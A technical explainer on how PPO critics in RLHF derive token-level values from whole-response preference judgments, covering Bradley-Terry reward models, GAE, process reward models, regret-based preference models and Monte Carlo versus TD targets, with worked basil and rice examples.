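# What token-level critics learn from whole-response human judgments

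## How one judgment of a response becomes a value for every token

Companies that build chat assistants commonly train their language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare finished responses and pick the better one, a second network learns to predict their picks, and the language model is then trained to write responses that the second network scores highly. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. People judge only the whole response, which can be hundreds of tokens long, but Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for this training, has to raise or lower the probability of each token separately. To do this, it uses a third network, the critic, which outputs a number after every token.

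Those numbers look a lot like a running grade for the response. Whether anyone should read them that way depends on where they come from, which is easiest to see by following one example through the whole process.

### From a preference to a score

Suppose a user asks how to keep a basil plant alive indoors, and the model writes two responses. Response A recommends a sunny windowsill and watering when the soil feels dry. Response B recommends a dark shelf and watering every day. A labeler, a contractor paid to compare responses, prefers A, but there is no record of whether the plant's location or the watering advice decided the choice.

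The next step turns many such choices into a scoring function. A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a finished response $y$ and outputs one number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that produces a single output at the last token. Developers train it with a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Under that model, the probability that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

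$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,A) - r_\theta(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then lowers the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other one:

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, the gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a labeler prefers A, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31, and the next update would change the scores more.

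Predicted preferences depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes none of them, as Lambert explains in the textbook chapter *Reward Modeling*. Developers can therefore choose where to put zero. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) shifted the scores so that responses written by the labelers averaged zero. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) had earlier done the same with human-written summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. A score of −1 therefore means that a response is worse than the developers' chosen zero point, not that it is bad.

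### Prefix, return, value, advantage

The model under training, called the policy in reinforcement learning, writes a new response to the basil question. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) summarizes the standard description of this process. At each step, the state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The action is the next token, which the policy draws from its probability distribution over the vocabulary. Appending that token gives the next state, with no further randomness. The reward is zero at every step until the policy produces the token that ends the response, when it is the score of the whole response.

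The return from a prefix is the sum of the rewards still to come. Reinforcement learning often shrinks distant rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, but Stiennon and colleagues set $\gamma = 1$, which is now normal for language models. If the finished basil answer runs to 150 tokens and scores 2.0, the return is 2.0 from every token from the first to the 149th.

A return is the score of one response the policy wrote, while the value of a prefix is the average return over all the responses that could follow it. For example, the policy might finish the prefix "put the basil on a sunny windowsill and water it" four times, and these sampled continuations, called rollouts, might score 2, 2, −1 and 1. Their average, 1.0, is a rough estimate of the prefix's value, with a standard error of about 0.7. If the policy then adds the token "daily" and four new rollouts from the longer prefix score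 1, 0, −1 and −2, the average falls to −0.5. The change, −1.5, estimates the advantage of "daily" at that point, which is how much better or worse responses score on average after this token than after the policy's average choice.

In symbols, with $R$ for the final score, $s$ for a prefix, $a$ for a token and $\pi$ for the policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s,a], \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

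Because appending a token is deterministic and brings no reward before the end of the response, $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$ is the value of the next prefix, and a token's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. At the last token, the score replaces the value after. Advantages at a prefix average zero when weighted by the policy's token probabilities, so if "daily" has an advantage of −1.5, some other token must have a positive one. The advantage of "daily" also depends on $\pi$, and would be less negative under a policy that often took back the bad advice later in the response.

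None of this adds detail to the labeler's choice. *From r to Q* (2024) applies the Bradley-Terry model to trajectories, which are complete sequences of prefixes and tokens. If a response's score is the sum of its token rewards, only the totals for A and B enter the loss, so for any one comparison, every way of dividing those totals among the tokens fits the labeler's choice equally well.

### Training the critic

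Running rollouts from every prefix of every response would take far too much compute, so PPO trains a network, the critic $V_\phi$, to predict the values. According to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), the critic usually has the reward model's architecture, but with the output layer applied at any response token, and it starts from the reward model's weights. Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. had earlier initialized their critics from reward models too. In these networks, the output at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones, so a single pass over a response yields a prediction for every prefix in it.

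The critic's loss is a squared error:

$$L_{\text{critic}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat{R}_t)^2\big]$$

Here $\hat{R}_t$ is the training target for the prefix at step $t$. In the simplest case, it is the return that the finished response received. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a response that receives a return of 0.73, so the target is 0.73 at every token. The critic's predictions along the response are 0.45, 0.55, 0.62, 0.68, 0.71 and finally 0.73.

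PPO turns such predictions into advantages with a formula from robotics research, generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed and named:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Each $\delta_t$ is the change in predicted value across one token, plus any reward that arrives at that token.

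The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much later changes in the critic's prediction count when PPO credits a token. At $\lambda = 0$ only the token's own change counts, so the token between the first two predictions in Lambert's example gets 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. At $\lambda = 1$ all later changes count in full and the intermediate predictions cancel, so the same token gets the final reward minus the prediction before the token, 0.73 − 0.45 = 0.28. At $\lambda = 0.95$ it gets about 0.26. A low $\lambda$ makes the advantages less noisy but more exposed to the critic's errors. At $\lambda = 1$ the expected update to the policy is correct however wrong the critic is, but each estimate varies with the tokens that happen to be sampled afterwards. Schulman and colleagues usually got the best results with $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99, on simulated robots whose reward came from physical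 quantities such as forward speed. Many implementations also use $\lambda$ in the critic's target, by setting $\hat{R}_t = \hat{A}_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$, where $V_{\text{old}}$ is the critic's prediction from before the update. With $\lambda = 1$ this gives the Monte Carlo target (the observed return), and with $\lambda = 0$ it gives the one-step temporal-difference target (the next prefix's predicted value).

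The basil example has so far left out a penalty that RLHF developers also subtract when the policy drifts from a frozen reference model, usually the version from before reinforcement learning. In the formulation in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), every token gets the reward $-\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which compares the two models' probabilities for that token, and the last token also gets the reward model's score. The critic then predicts the score minus the penalties still to come. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports $\beta = 0.05$ for most of its runs. At that setting, if the log-ratio averaged 0.1 per token, a made-up but plausible figure, the penalties over 200 remaining tokens would total 1.0, as much as the entire value of the basil prefix. A prefix with many tokens left to write could therefore have a lower value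 because of a penalty that no labeler considered.

### One label, different values

If every prefix of a response gets the same label, why doesn't the critic just learn a flat line at 0.73?

Every answer to the basil question starts from the same prompt, so the prompt gets one label from each answer. Suppose four training responses share the prefix about the windowsill and score 2, 2, −1 and 1. The critic can output only one number $v$ for that prefix, and the total squared error, $(v-2)^2 + (v-2)^2 + (v+1)^2 + (v-1)^2$, is smallest at the mean, $v = 1.0$, which is also the value the rollouts gave. Training on squared error always moves the critic's output towards the mean of the labels, so the critic can estimate an expected score even though no label states it. After the four responses diverge, their prefixes have different labels, so the correct values can differ.

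This argument gets weaker further into a response. By token 40, the exact prefix has probably never occurred before, so its one label can't be averaged with others. From there on, the critic depends on generalization. After training on many low-scoring responses that recommend daily watering, a network may output a low value for a new prefix that gives the same advice in other words. It may also respond to something else the low-scoring responses shared, such as their tone. The loss does not distinguish between the two as long as both predict the score.

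A critic can also fit its labels too well, because the policy learns only from the critic's errors on individual responses. Schulman and colleagues consider the extreme case in which the critic matches the data so closely that every $\delta_t$ is zero. The critic's values then form a flat line across each response, all the advantages are zero, and the policy learns nothing from the batch.

### From intent to critic

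The basil example has now passed through a chain of stand-ins:

human intent → judgment → reward model → training target → critic

Meaning can go missing at each arrow, and for the first two there are measurements.

A labeler's judgment can differ from what the user wanted because the labeler is usually not the person who wrote the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers had to infer the user's intent from the prompt, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues cite an earlier RLHF project whose summaries pleased the labelers but struck the researchers as fairly poor. By giving their own labelers detailed instructions and constant feedback, Stiennon and colleagues got them to agree with researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Some of this disagreement probably comes from close calls, but a critic that learns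 from the scores can't tell a close call from a clear one unless the scores reflect the difference.

The reward model then has to predict these judgments. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of labelers and tested them on a fifth, accuracy was about 70%, close to the 73% agreement among the labelers. But average accuracy can hide systematic errors. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries. When the edits also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. They also trained policies harder and harder against an earlier reward model, and its scores eventually became negatively correlated with human preference, so a critic that predicted those scores perfectly would have been misleading about which summaries people preferred.

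The training target depends not only on the human judgment but also on the drift penalty, $\lambda$ and the behavior of whichever policy writes the continuations. The critic then approximates that target. Shen and colleagues warn that sparse or binary rewards can make the targets noisy and the critic unstable, which is partly why some newer algorithms do without a critic.

In tasks with a verifiable reward, such as a mathematics problem with a known final answer, an automatic check replaces both the labeler and the reward model. Experiments on such tasks can show how well a critic learns to predict a final reward, but not whether a reward learned from people was worth predicting.

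### Two ways to get a score for every prefix

The critic described so far learns during PPO. It needs a reward model that has already been trained, it trains on responses that the current policy has just written, and the values it should predict change with the policy.

The other route trains prefix scores directly on the preference pairs, without reinforcement learning. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) keeps the Bradley-Terry loss at the last token and adds terms that pull the reward model's earlier outputs towards its final score and towards each other. The targets resemble a critic's, but the continuations come from the models or people who wrote the training responses. If those writers rarely recovered after "daily", −0.5 could be the right value for them but too low for a policy that recovers more often.

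An ordinary reward model does not belong in either group, because its loss uses only the output at the last token, even though the network can output a number at every token. Nikulkov trained seven ordinary reward models on a public set of preference pairs and compared their scores halfway through each response. The preferred response scored higher in 48% to 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On finished responses, it scored higher in 84% to 94%. A PPO critic initialized from such a model therefore starts with good value estimates at the last token but very little useful information at earlier tokens.

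## Say what an intermediate value is supposed to mean

We can't judge whether a critic's output at token 40 is right until we decide what it should measure. People usually take such scores to mean one of four things, which a small arithmetic problem can distinguish.

A user asks how much rice to cook for 14 people if 600 grams feeds 4. The policy writes: "That's 150 grams each, and 14 × 150 = 2,000." The product should be 2,100. Suppose an automatic check gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is 2,100 grams and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that this policy usually rereads its arithmetic, so that 90 of 100 rollouts from here end with the right answer. A score for this prefix could mean:

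- the expected final reward under the current policy, which is about 0.9;
- the quality of the text so far, which is mixed, since the method is right and the result is wrong;
- the correctness of the latest step, which is 0;
- the judgment a person would give of the fragment, which depends on the person. A teacher marking it as it stands would take points off, while a colleague who expects the writer to check the sum might not mind.

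A correct step can also have a low expected reward, and so a low value, if it begins an approach that the policy can't finish.

Research on process reward models, which score each step of a solution, has often conflated these two meanings. Developers commonly label a step by sampling completions from it and counting how many reach the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, object that such labels measure the chance of future success, while a process reward model should determine whether the current step is correct. They checked by hand a sample of responses with right final answers and found that a substantial share contained faulty steps, and that this share grew with the difficulty of the problems. *SCAN* (2025) attributes the mismatch to mistakes by the model that writes the completions. *Process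 Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead defines a step's quality as the prefix's probability of success, which makes the two meanings the same by definition.

Either convention is workable, but they call for different arithmetic. If each score is the probability that one step is correct, multiplying the scores to grade a whole solution makes some sense. If each score is the chance of final success, multiplying counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. Five scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.59, although the chance of success after the fifth step is still 0.9. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern when they used step scores to pick the best of eight solutions. Models trained on completion counts did best using only the last score, while models trained on labels from people or from a judging language model did better with the product or the minimum.

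### What squared error trains the critic to predict

Of the four meanings, only the expected final reward is what the critic's loss trains it to output. To see this, fix a prefix $s$, let $R$ be the final reward of a continuation sampled from the policy, and let $m = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]$. If the critic outputs $v$, its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(v-R)^2 \mid s] = (v-m)^2 + 2(v-m)\,\mathbb{E}[m-R \mid s] + \mathbb{E}[(m-R)^2 \mid s].$$

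The middle term is zero because the mean of $R$ is $m$. The last term is the variance of the reward, which the critic can't change. That leaves $(v-m)^2$, which is smallest at $v = m$. For rewards of 0 or 1, the cross-entropy loss common in process reward modeling is also smallest, on average, at $v = m$.

This expression includes neither the correctness of the latest step nor anyone's opinion of the fragment. Both affect the best output only to the extent that they help predict $R$. Nikulkov makes the same distinction for prefix scores, which represent the "expected final outcome after continuation, not intrinsic prefix quality."

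Because of the variance term, even a perfect critic has a positive loss. At the rice prefix, the loss would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, because one rollout in ten fails and nothing in the prefix shows which. The proof also describes the best possible output, which a real network with limited data will only approximate.

### Ideal values have no predictable drift

If every value is a conditional expectation, the values along a response obey a strict rule. Take the average of the next value over all the tokens the policy might choose:

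$$\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid s_{t+1}] \,\big|\, s_t\big] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t] = V^\pi(s_t).$$

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game. It can jump at any moment, but nobody can predict whether it will rise or fall on average. Similarly, if someone can tell from the prefix alone that a critic's value is about to fall on average, the value is already too high.

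Correct values can still appear to drift if you plot only the successful responses. Suppose a prefix has a value of 0.5, and the next token takes it to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. Of the responses that end up correct, four in five passed through 0.8, so their average value after that token is 0.68. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the average value among responses with correct answers never decreases from one prefix to the next. A rising curve over successful responses is therefore not evidence that a critic can identify good steps.

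The rule holds on average, so the curve for a single response need not follow it. Bachmann and colleagues used rollouts to estimate success probabilities along correct solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with automatically checkable answers. Depending on the model, only 15% to 45% of the curves rose more or less steadily. The rest had clear drops, often where the model digressed. An average can rise while most of the curves behind it go up and down, so this result doesn't contradict their theorem, although Bachmann and colleagues describe it as doing so.

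The drift penalty from RLHF is another source of movement. When each token carries its own penalty, the total still to come shrinks as the response goes on, and the rule becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t] = V^\pi(s_t) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) \mid s_t\big],$$

and the average log-ratio on the right is never negative. Correct values therefore tend to rise along a response even if the text gets no better. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses a formulation without this drift. It charges the whole penalty at the end of the response, so the value of each prefix also includes the penalty for tokens already written.

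### The same text has different values for different writers

The superscript in $V^\pi$ is easy to overlook. Some authors write the policy into the definition explicitly, as in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), where the quantity to predict is the probability that a given policy completes a given prefix successfully. Suppose that a weaker policy than the one in the rice example hardly ever rereads its arithmetic. Both policies happen to write exactly the same response, in which the mistake gets corrected:

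| The prefix ends after | Value, careful policy | Value, careless policy |
|---|---|---|
| the question | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| "14 × 150 = 2,000" | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| "Wait, that should be 2,100" | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| the final answer (reward) | 1 | 1 |

Both columns can be exactly right, because they describe policies that differ in how often they recover from the slip. The careful policy usually recovers, so the slip matters little. The careless policy nearly always fails after it, and only rarely has the luck to produce "Wait".

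With real models, the dependence is large. Bachmann and colleagues took problems that a weak model had failed to solve and let it continue from part of a stronger model's reasoning. As little as the first 20% was enough to improve its results significantly, because the prefix supplied reasoning that the weak model, unlike the strong one, could not produce itself.

A network that sees only the prefix must give the same number for both columns of the table. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, compared published process reward models with rollouts on mathematics problems and found that the scores were often too optimistic, especially for weaker models and harder problems. They find this unsurprising because the chance of success depends on the model and the sampling method, neither of which the network receives as input. A PPO critic faces a similar problem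 over time. As the policy learns to check its sums, the correct value of the rice prefix rises, although the text and people's judgment of it stay the same.

### Any score can be split over tokens

In the careless policy's column, the changes are −0.50, +0.80 and +0.10. They add up to 0.40, which is the final reward minus the starting value. This always happens. For a response of $T$ tokens,

$$R - V(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-2}\big[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] + \big[R - V(s_{T-1})\big],$$

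because every value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

The intermediate values cancel even when they are wrong. If 7 and −3 replaced 0.10 and 0.90 in the table, the changes would be +6.4, −10 and +4, which still add up to 0.40. Any score for a whole response can be split exactly over its tokens in infinitely many ways, so the fact that the numbers behind a heat map add up to the reward is not evidence that the map shows what the labeler liked.

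Nikulkov writes a reward model's score as a sum of this kind and suggests that the token increments can help explain the score and diagnose the model. They may, but only if training has made the intermediate scores meaningful. Ordinary reward models satisfy the same identity even though their scores halfway through a response are close to guesswork.

For a given policy, one split stands out, because the true values are the only numbers that end at the reward and have no predictable drift on the way. But the policy determines which split this is. A labeler would have given the rice answer the same grade whichever policy wrote it, while the value drops at "2,000" by 0.05 in one column and 0.50 in the other.

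### Some judgments belong to the whole response

Suppose an answer about basil opens by recommending the kitchen windowsill and ends by calling the bathroom the best place for the plant. Either sentence would be fine alone, but the labeler marks the answer down because they conflict. If the policy rarely contradicts itself, the value stays high after the first sentence and falls at the second. The critic can in principle get this right, since the prefix contains everything written earlier. But the drop marks the point at which the low score became likely, so it occurs at the later sentence even though an editor could fix the answer by changing either one.

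Changes in value don't reveal a fault that the policy commits every time. Suppose a policy ends every answer with a paragraph repeating what it has just said, and labelers take off half a point for this. The value at the prompt already includes that loss, as does the value of every later prefix, so the value doesn't change when the repetition arrives. The effect of the fault shows up only if the policy happens to stop early, in which case the token that ends the response gets an advantage of +0.5.

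### What people judge when they judge a fragment

The remaining possible meaning is a person's judgment of a fragment, and the best data on such judgments come from simulated driving. Algorithms that learn rewards from comparisons of fragments usually assume that people prefer the fragment with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) doubted this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In one of their examples, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The speeding car has the higher sum so far, but few people would prefer its situation.

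Their alternative is regret, which measures how far a fragment falls short of the best possible behavior. In a task without randomness, the regret of a fragment $\sigma$ that runs from $s_0$ to $s_{\text{end}}$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $V^*$ is the value under an optimal policy. The car near the wall has a terrible $V^*(s_{\text{end}})$, so its regret is high.

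To test which model people follow, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a game about driving a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars of imaginary money, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. Removing people who misunderstood the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On held-out choices, the regret model had a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model. The difference is modest, but a more direct test also favored the regret model. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the drive that had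 improved the van's prospects more.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret, a developer who fits a "reward" for each step is actually estimating the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. The regret of a fragment is the negative of the sum of its optimal advantages, so a function whose sums predict regret-based choices is an estimate of $A^*$. In the delivery game, a move along the best route over plain road has a reward of −1, because it costs a dollar, but an optimal advantage of 0, because no other move would have been better. Used as a reward, an exact $A^*$ leads to the same optimal policies. Errors in the estimate can change this. For example, if driving in a circle has a slightly positive total, the best policy under the learned reward is to keep circling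 and never reach the destination.

For finished responses, however, the two models make identical predictions. The two responses a labeler compares start from the same prompt, so $V^*(s_0)$ cancels, and both have ended, so $V^*(s_{\text{end}})$ is zero. Only the summed reward is left. Whole-response labels therefore can't show whether a function fitted to individual tokens is a reward or an advantage. Knox and colleagues treat the entire response as one action and generating it token by token as a convenience. They think the distinction between reward and advantage starts to matter in multi-turn conversations.

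The meaning of an intermediate value also matters when people grade prefixes. In RLHF the reward model's score arrives at the end, so, drift penalties aside, every unfinished fragment has a summed reward of zero. If people judged fragments by summed reward, they would be indifferent between any two of them. Any preference must therefore come from what people expect next, and the proposals differ on what that is. Under the regret model, people imagine that a perfect writer will continue the fragment. That writer would correct "2,000", so if the automatic check is the only reward, the mistake has no regret. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) objects that people may not know the optimal policy, and assumes instead that people roughly predict how the policy they are watching will continue. That would bring their judgments close to a critic's values. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*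 (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024), the choice depends on the person's own beliefs about the future, which may be wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) writes this model as the rewards so far plus the reward the person anticipates. On this view, the teacher and the colleague who disagreed about the rice fragment may have the same standards but different expectations.

Those expectations also depend on the instructions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, changed how people compared drives without changing the game's rewards. Training people to use either regret or summed reward moved their choices close to the intended model. When people in a follow-up experiment applied their training in a new domain, their choices did not conform to one of the models, possibly because the task was too tiring. Changing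 only the wording of the question had a smaller and less reliable effect. Anyone who collects human scores for prefixes should therefore tell annotators what to assume about the rest of the response, and report that assumption with the scores.

### When the value does not fall at the mistake

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct. They used the critic's value at the last token as the model's confidence in its answer. On 100 very hard problems, this confidence had a calibration error of 0.061, the lowest of the 15 models and variants they compared. GPT-5, which stated its confidence in words, had the next lowest error, 0.160.

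Within a response, the values were less useful. They fell when the model noticed a contradiction, resorted to guessing or used up its token budget without getting far, but not at the earlier mistake that had caused the contradiction. They rose when the model verified a conclusion, but not at the steps that had led to it. Wu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and show two samples. They attribute the pattern to the critic learning to predict whether the final solution will succeed, not whether the current step is correct.

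The distinction is real, but it doesn't explain the observation by itself. If a mistake lowers the chance of a correct final answer, the expected final reward falls at the mistake, by definition. Suppose the true value is 0.7 before a mistake, 80% of the continuations after it run into a contradiction, and the value at the contradiction is 0.3. Even if all the other continuations succeed, the value right after the mistake is at most 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44. A critic that still outputs 0.7 at that point and drops only at the contradiction is overestimating the expected final reward, which is what it was trained to predict.

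The explanation works if the mistake was mostly harmless, perhaps because the policy usually noticed and corrected such mistakes but didn't in this response. Otherwise, the network more likely couldn't recognize the mistake and reacted to later words that signaled a problem. Wu and colleagues come close to saying this when they describe the critic as a "semantic classifier." Such a critic could still be well calibrated at the last token, because by then the text includes the contradiction and whatever the model did about it.

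Rollouts on other mathematics problems show that true values can behave in both ways. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) described a search for single tokens that sharply change the chance of success. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined solutions by seven models token by token, running 64 rollouts from each position and checking the answers automatically. In one solution, a model factoring 1,092 wrote a second 7 where a 3 belonged, and the probability of success collapsed at that token. In another, the probability fell from 0.69 to 0.34 and later from 0.44 to 0.16, but neither drop was at the arithmetic mistake. It recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct itself. Of the 358 solutions with at least one sharp drop, 32.4% still reached the right answer.

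The critic that Wu and colleagues trained may have been right about a harmless mistake or missed a serious one, and we can't tell which from its values alone. Comparing rollouts from just before and just after the mistake could show which. With 64 rollouts on each side, the smallest drop that Ko and colleagues would count is 0.18, so detecting a smaller one would take more rollouts.

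## Choose a training target: Monte Carlo returns or temporal differences

The correct value of a prefix is the average score of all the responses that could follow it, but during training the critic usually sees only one of them. Developers can train the critic to predict that response's final score at every prefix, which is the Monte Carlo target, or to match its own output one token later, which is the temporal-difference (TD) target. TD needs much less data in many reinforcement learning problems, but most of the reason for that doesn't apply to text.

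### The two procedures

Monte Carlo training moves the critic's output at every prefix towards the final score $R$, which was 0.73 in Lambert's example. One-step TD training moves it towards the critic's output at the next prefix, so the first five targets in that example are 0.55, 0.62, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.73. Only the last prefix has $R$ itself as its target. The training code treats these targets as fixed numbers during each update, then computes new ones from the updated critic.

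Setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 mixes the two. If the response has $T$ tokens and the only reward comes at the end, the target for the prefix at step $t$ is

$$\hat{R}_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{T-t-1}\lambda^{n-1}\,V_\phi(s_{t+n}) \;+\; \lambda^{T-t-1}R.$$

The weights add up to 1, so the target is an average of the critic's later outputs and the final score.

The classical argument for mixing Monte Carlo and TD targets is that it trades variance against bias. In the previous section's rice example, 90% of continuations from the prefix end with the right answer, so the Monte Carlo target is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The average is right, but a single target has a standard deviation of 0.3 because it depends on everything the policy writes afterwards. A TD target is much less noisy because it depends only on the next token, which usually changes the chance of a right answer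 very little. But if the critic wrongly outputs 0.6 for the next prefix, the TD target is also 0.6, and more samples won't help until the critic improves at that prefix.

That improvement moves backwards from the end of the response. If the critic is a table with a separate entry for each prefix, and each update changes all the entries at once, the score of a 150-token response reaches the last prefix in the first update and the prompt only in the 150th. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) consider one-step targets inappropriate for RLHF for this reason, since the reward model's score arrives only at the final token, and they use the mixed target instead.

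### When TD saves data

*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) explains why someone would train a critic on its own outputs in the simplest setting, with a finite number of states, a table of values and a batch of independent episodes.

In one of their examples, a shop shows each visitor one of 100 versions of a web page. Some visitors click through to a checkout page, and some of those buy. Monte Carlo estimates the value of version 17 as the share of its visitors who buy. TD estimates the sale rate at the checkout from everyone who got there, whichever version they saw, and multiplies it by version 17's click rate. Because the checkout estimate uses about 100 times as much data, it is far more precise.

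Cheikhi and Russo measure how much an estimate gains from such sharing. For a state $s$ and a later state $s'$, their coupling coefficient $C(s,s')$ is the share of all visits to $s'$ that come after a visit to $s$. The inverse trajectory pooling coefficient of $s$ is a weighted average of these shares:

$$C(s) = \sum_{s'} \mu_s(s')\,C(s,s'), \qquad \mu_s(s') \propto \mathbb{E}[\text{visits to } s' \mid \text{start at } s]\times \text{Var}[\text{reward} + \text{next value} \mid s'].$$

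The weights are largest for states that episodes from $s$ visit often and where the next step is hard to predict. As the batch grows, the ratio of TD's mean squared error to Monte Carlo's approaches the coefficient $C(s)$, so TD has much lower error than Monte Carlo when $C(s)$ is near 0 and no advantage when it is 1.

In the shop example, suppose all versions get equal traffic, one visitor in ten clicks, and one in ten of those who click buys. Version 17 accounts for 1% of the visits to the checkout, so its coupling coefficient with the checkout is 0.01. Its coefficient with itself is 1, as for any state. The checkout has ten times the weight of the page, so the average is about 0.10, and TD's squared error is a tenth of Monte Carlo's.

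TD can gain even more when the goal is to compare two states, which matters for PPO because an advantage is a difference between values. If one episode starts at $s$ and another at $s'$, the trajectory crossing time $H(s,s')$ is the expected number of steps until they have visited a state in common, under the pairing of episodes that makes this number smallest. Cheikhi and Russo prove that Monte Carlo's squared error for the difference grows with episode length, while TD's is at most a multiple of the crossing time. After two episodes cross, TD uses the same estimate for the rest of both, so any error in that estimate cancels when the values are subtracted. In a simulation with five states at each step and 120 steps, TD's squared error was about 5 times smaller than Monte Carlo's for single values and up to 100 times smaller for a difference.

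### Responses that diverge never meet again

All of these gains need episodes that pass through shared states. A small example shows what happens with and without them.

Suppose a batch contains four episodes. One goes from A to C and ends with a reward of 1. The other three go from B to C and end with rewards of 0, 0 and 1. Monte Carlo gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 1/3. TD gives C the average of all four rewards, 1/2, and gives A and B the same value. If what follows C doesn't depend on how the episode got there, 1/2 is the better estimate for A because it uses four rewards instead of one.

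Now let A and B be two opening sentences and C a sentence that can follow either. In text the state is the whole prefix, so "A, then C" and "B, then C" are different states with separate table entries. One of the four responses passes through the first and the other three pass through the second. TD gives these states values of 1 and 1/3 and passes the same values back to A and B, so its estimates match Monte Carlo's.

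This holds for any batch of responses. Let $n(s)$ be the number of responses in the batch that contain the prefix $s$. When TD has converged, the value of $s$ is the average of the values of the next prefixes $c$, weighted by how often each one occurs:

$$V(s) = \sum_{c} \frac{n(c)}{n(s)}\,V(c).$$

Work backwards from the ends of the responses. The value of the last prefix before the end is the average reward of the responses that finish from there. If the value of each $c$ is also the average reward of the responses that contain it, then

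$$V(s) = \sum_c \frac{n(c)}{n(s)}\cdot\frac{1}{n(c)}\sum_{i \text{ through } c} R_i = \frac{1}{n(s)}\sum_{i \text{ through } s} R_i,$$

because every response through $s$ goes on through exactly one $c$. (If a response ends right after $s$, its reward takes the place of $V(c)$.) The right-hand side is the Monte Carlo average. The mixed targets have the same solution for every $\lambda$.

Every response that reaches a longer prefix has already passed through all the shorter ones it contains, so in Cheikhi and Russo's terms, every coupling coefficient and $C(s)$ equal 1. The crossing time of two prefixes that have diverged is the time until both responses have ended. Cheikhi and Russo point out the same effect in their shop example, where TD can't pool data across page versions and behaves like Monte Carlo if the checkout state also records which version the visitor saw.

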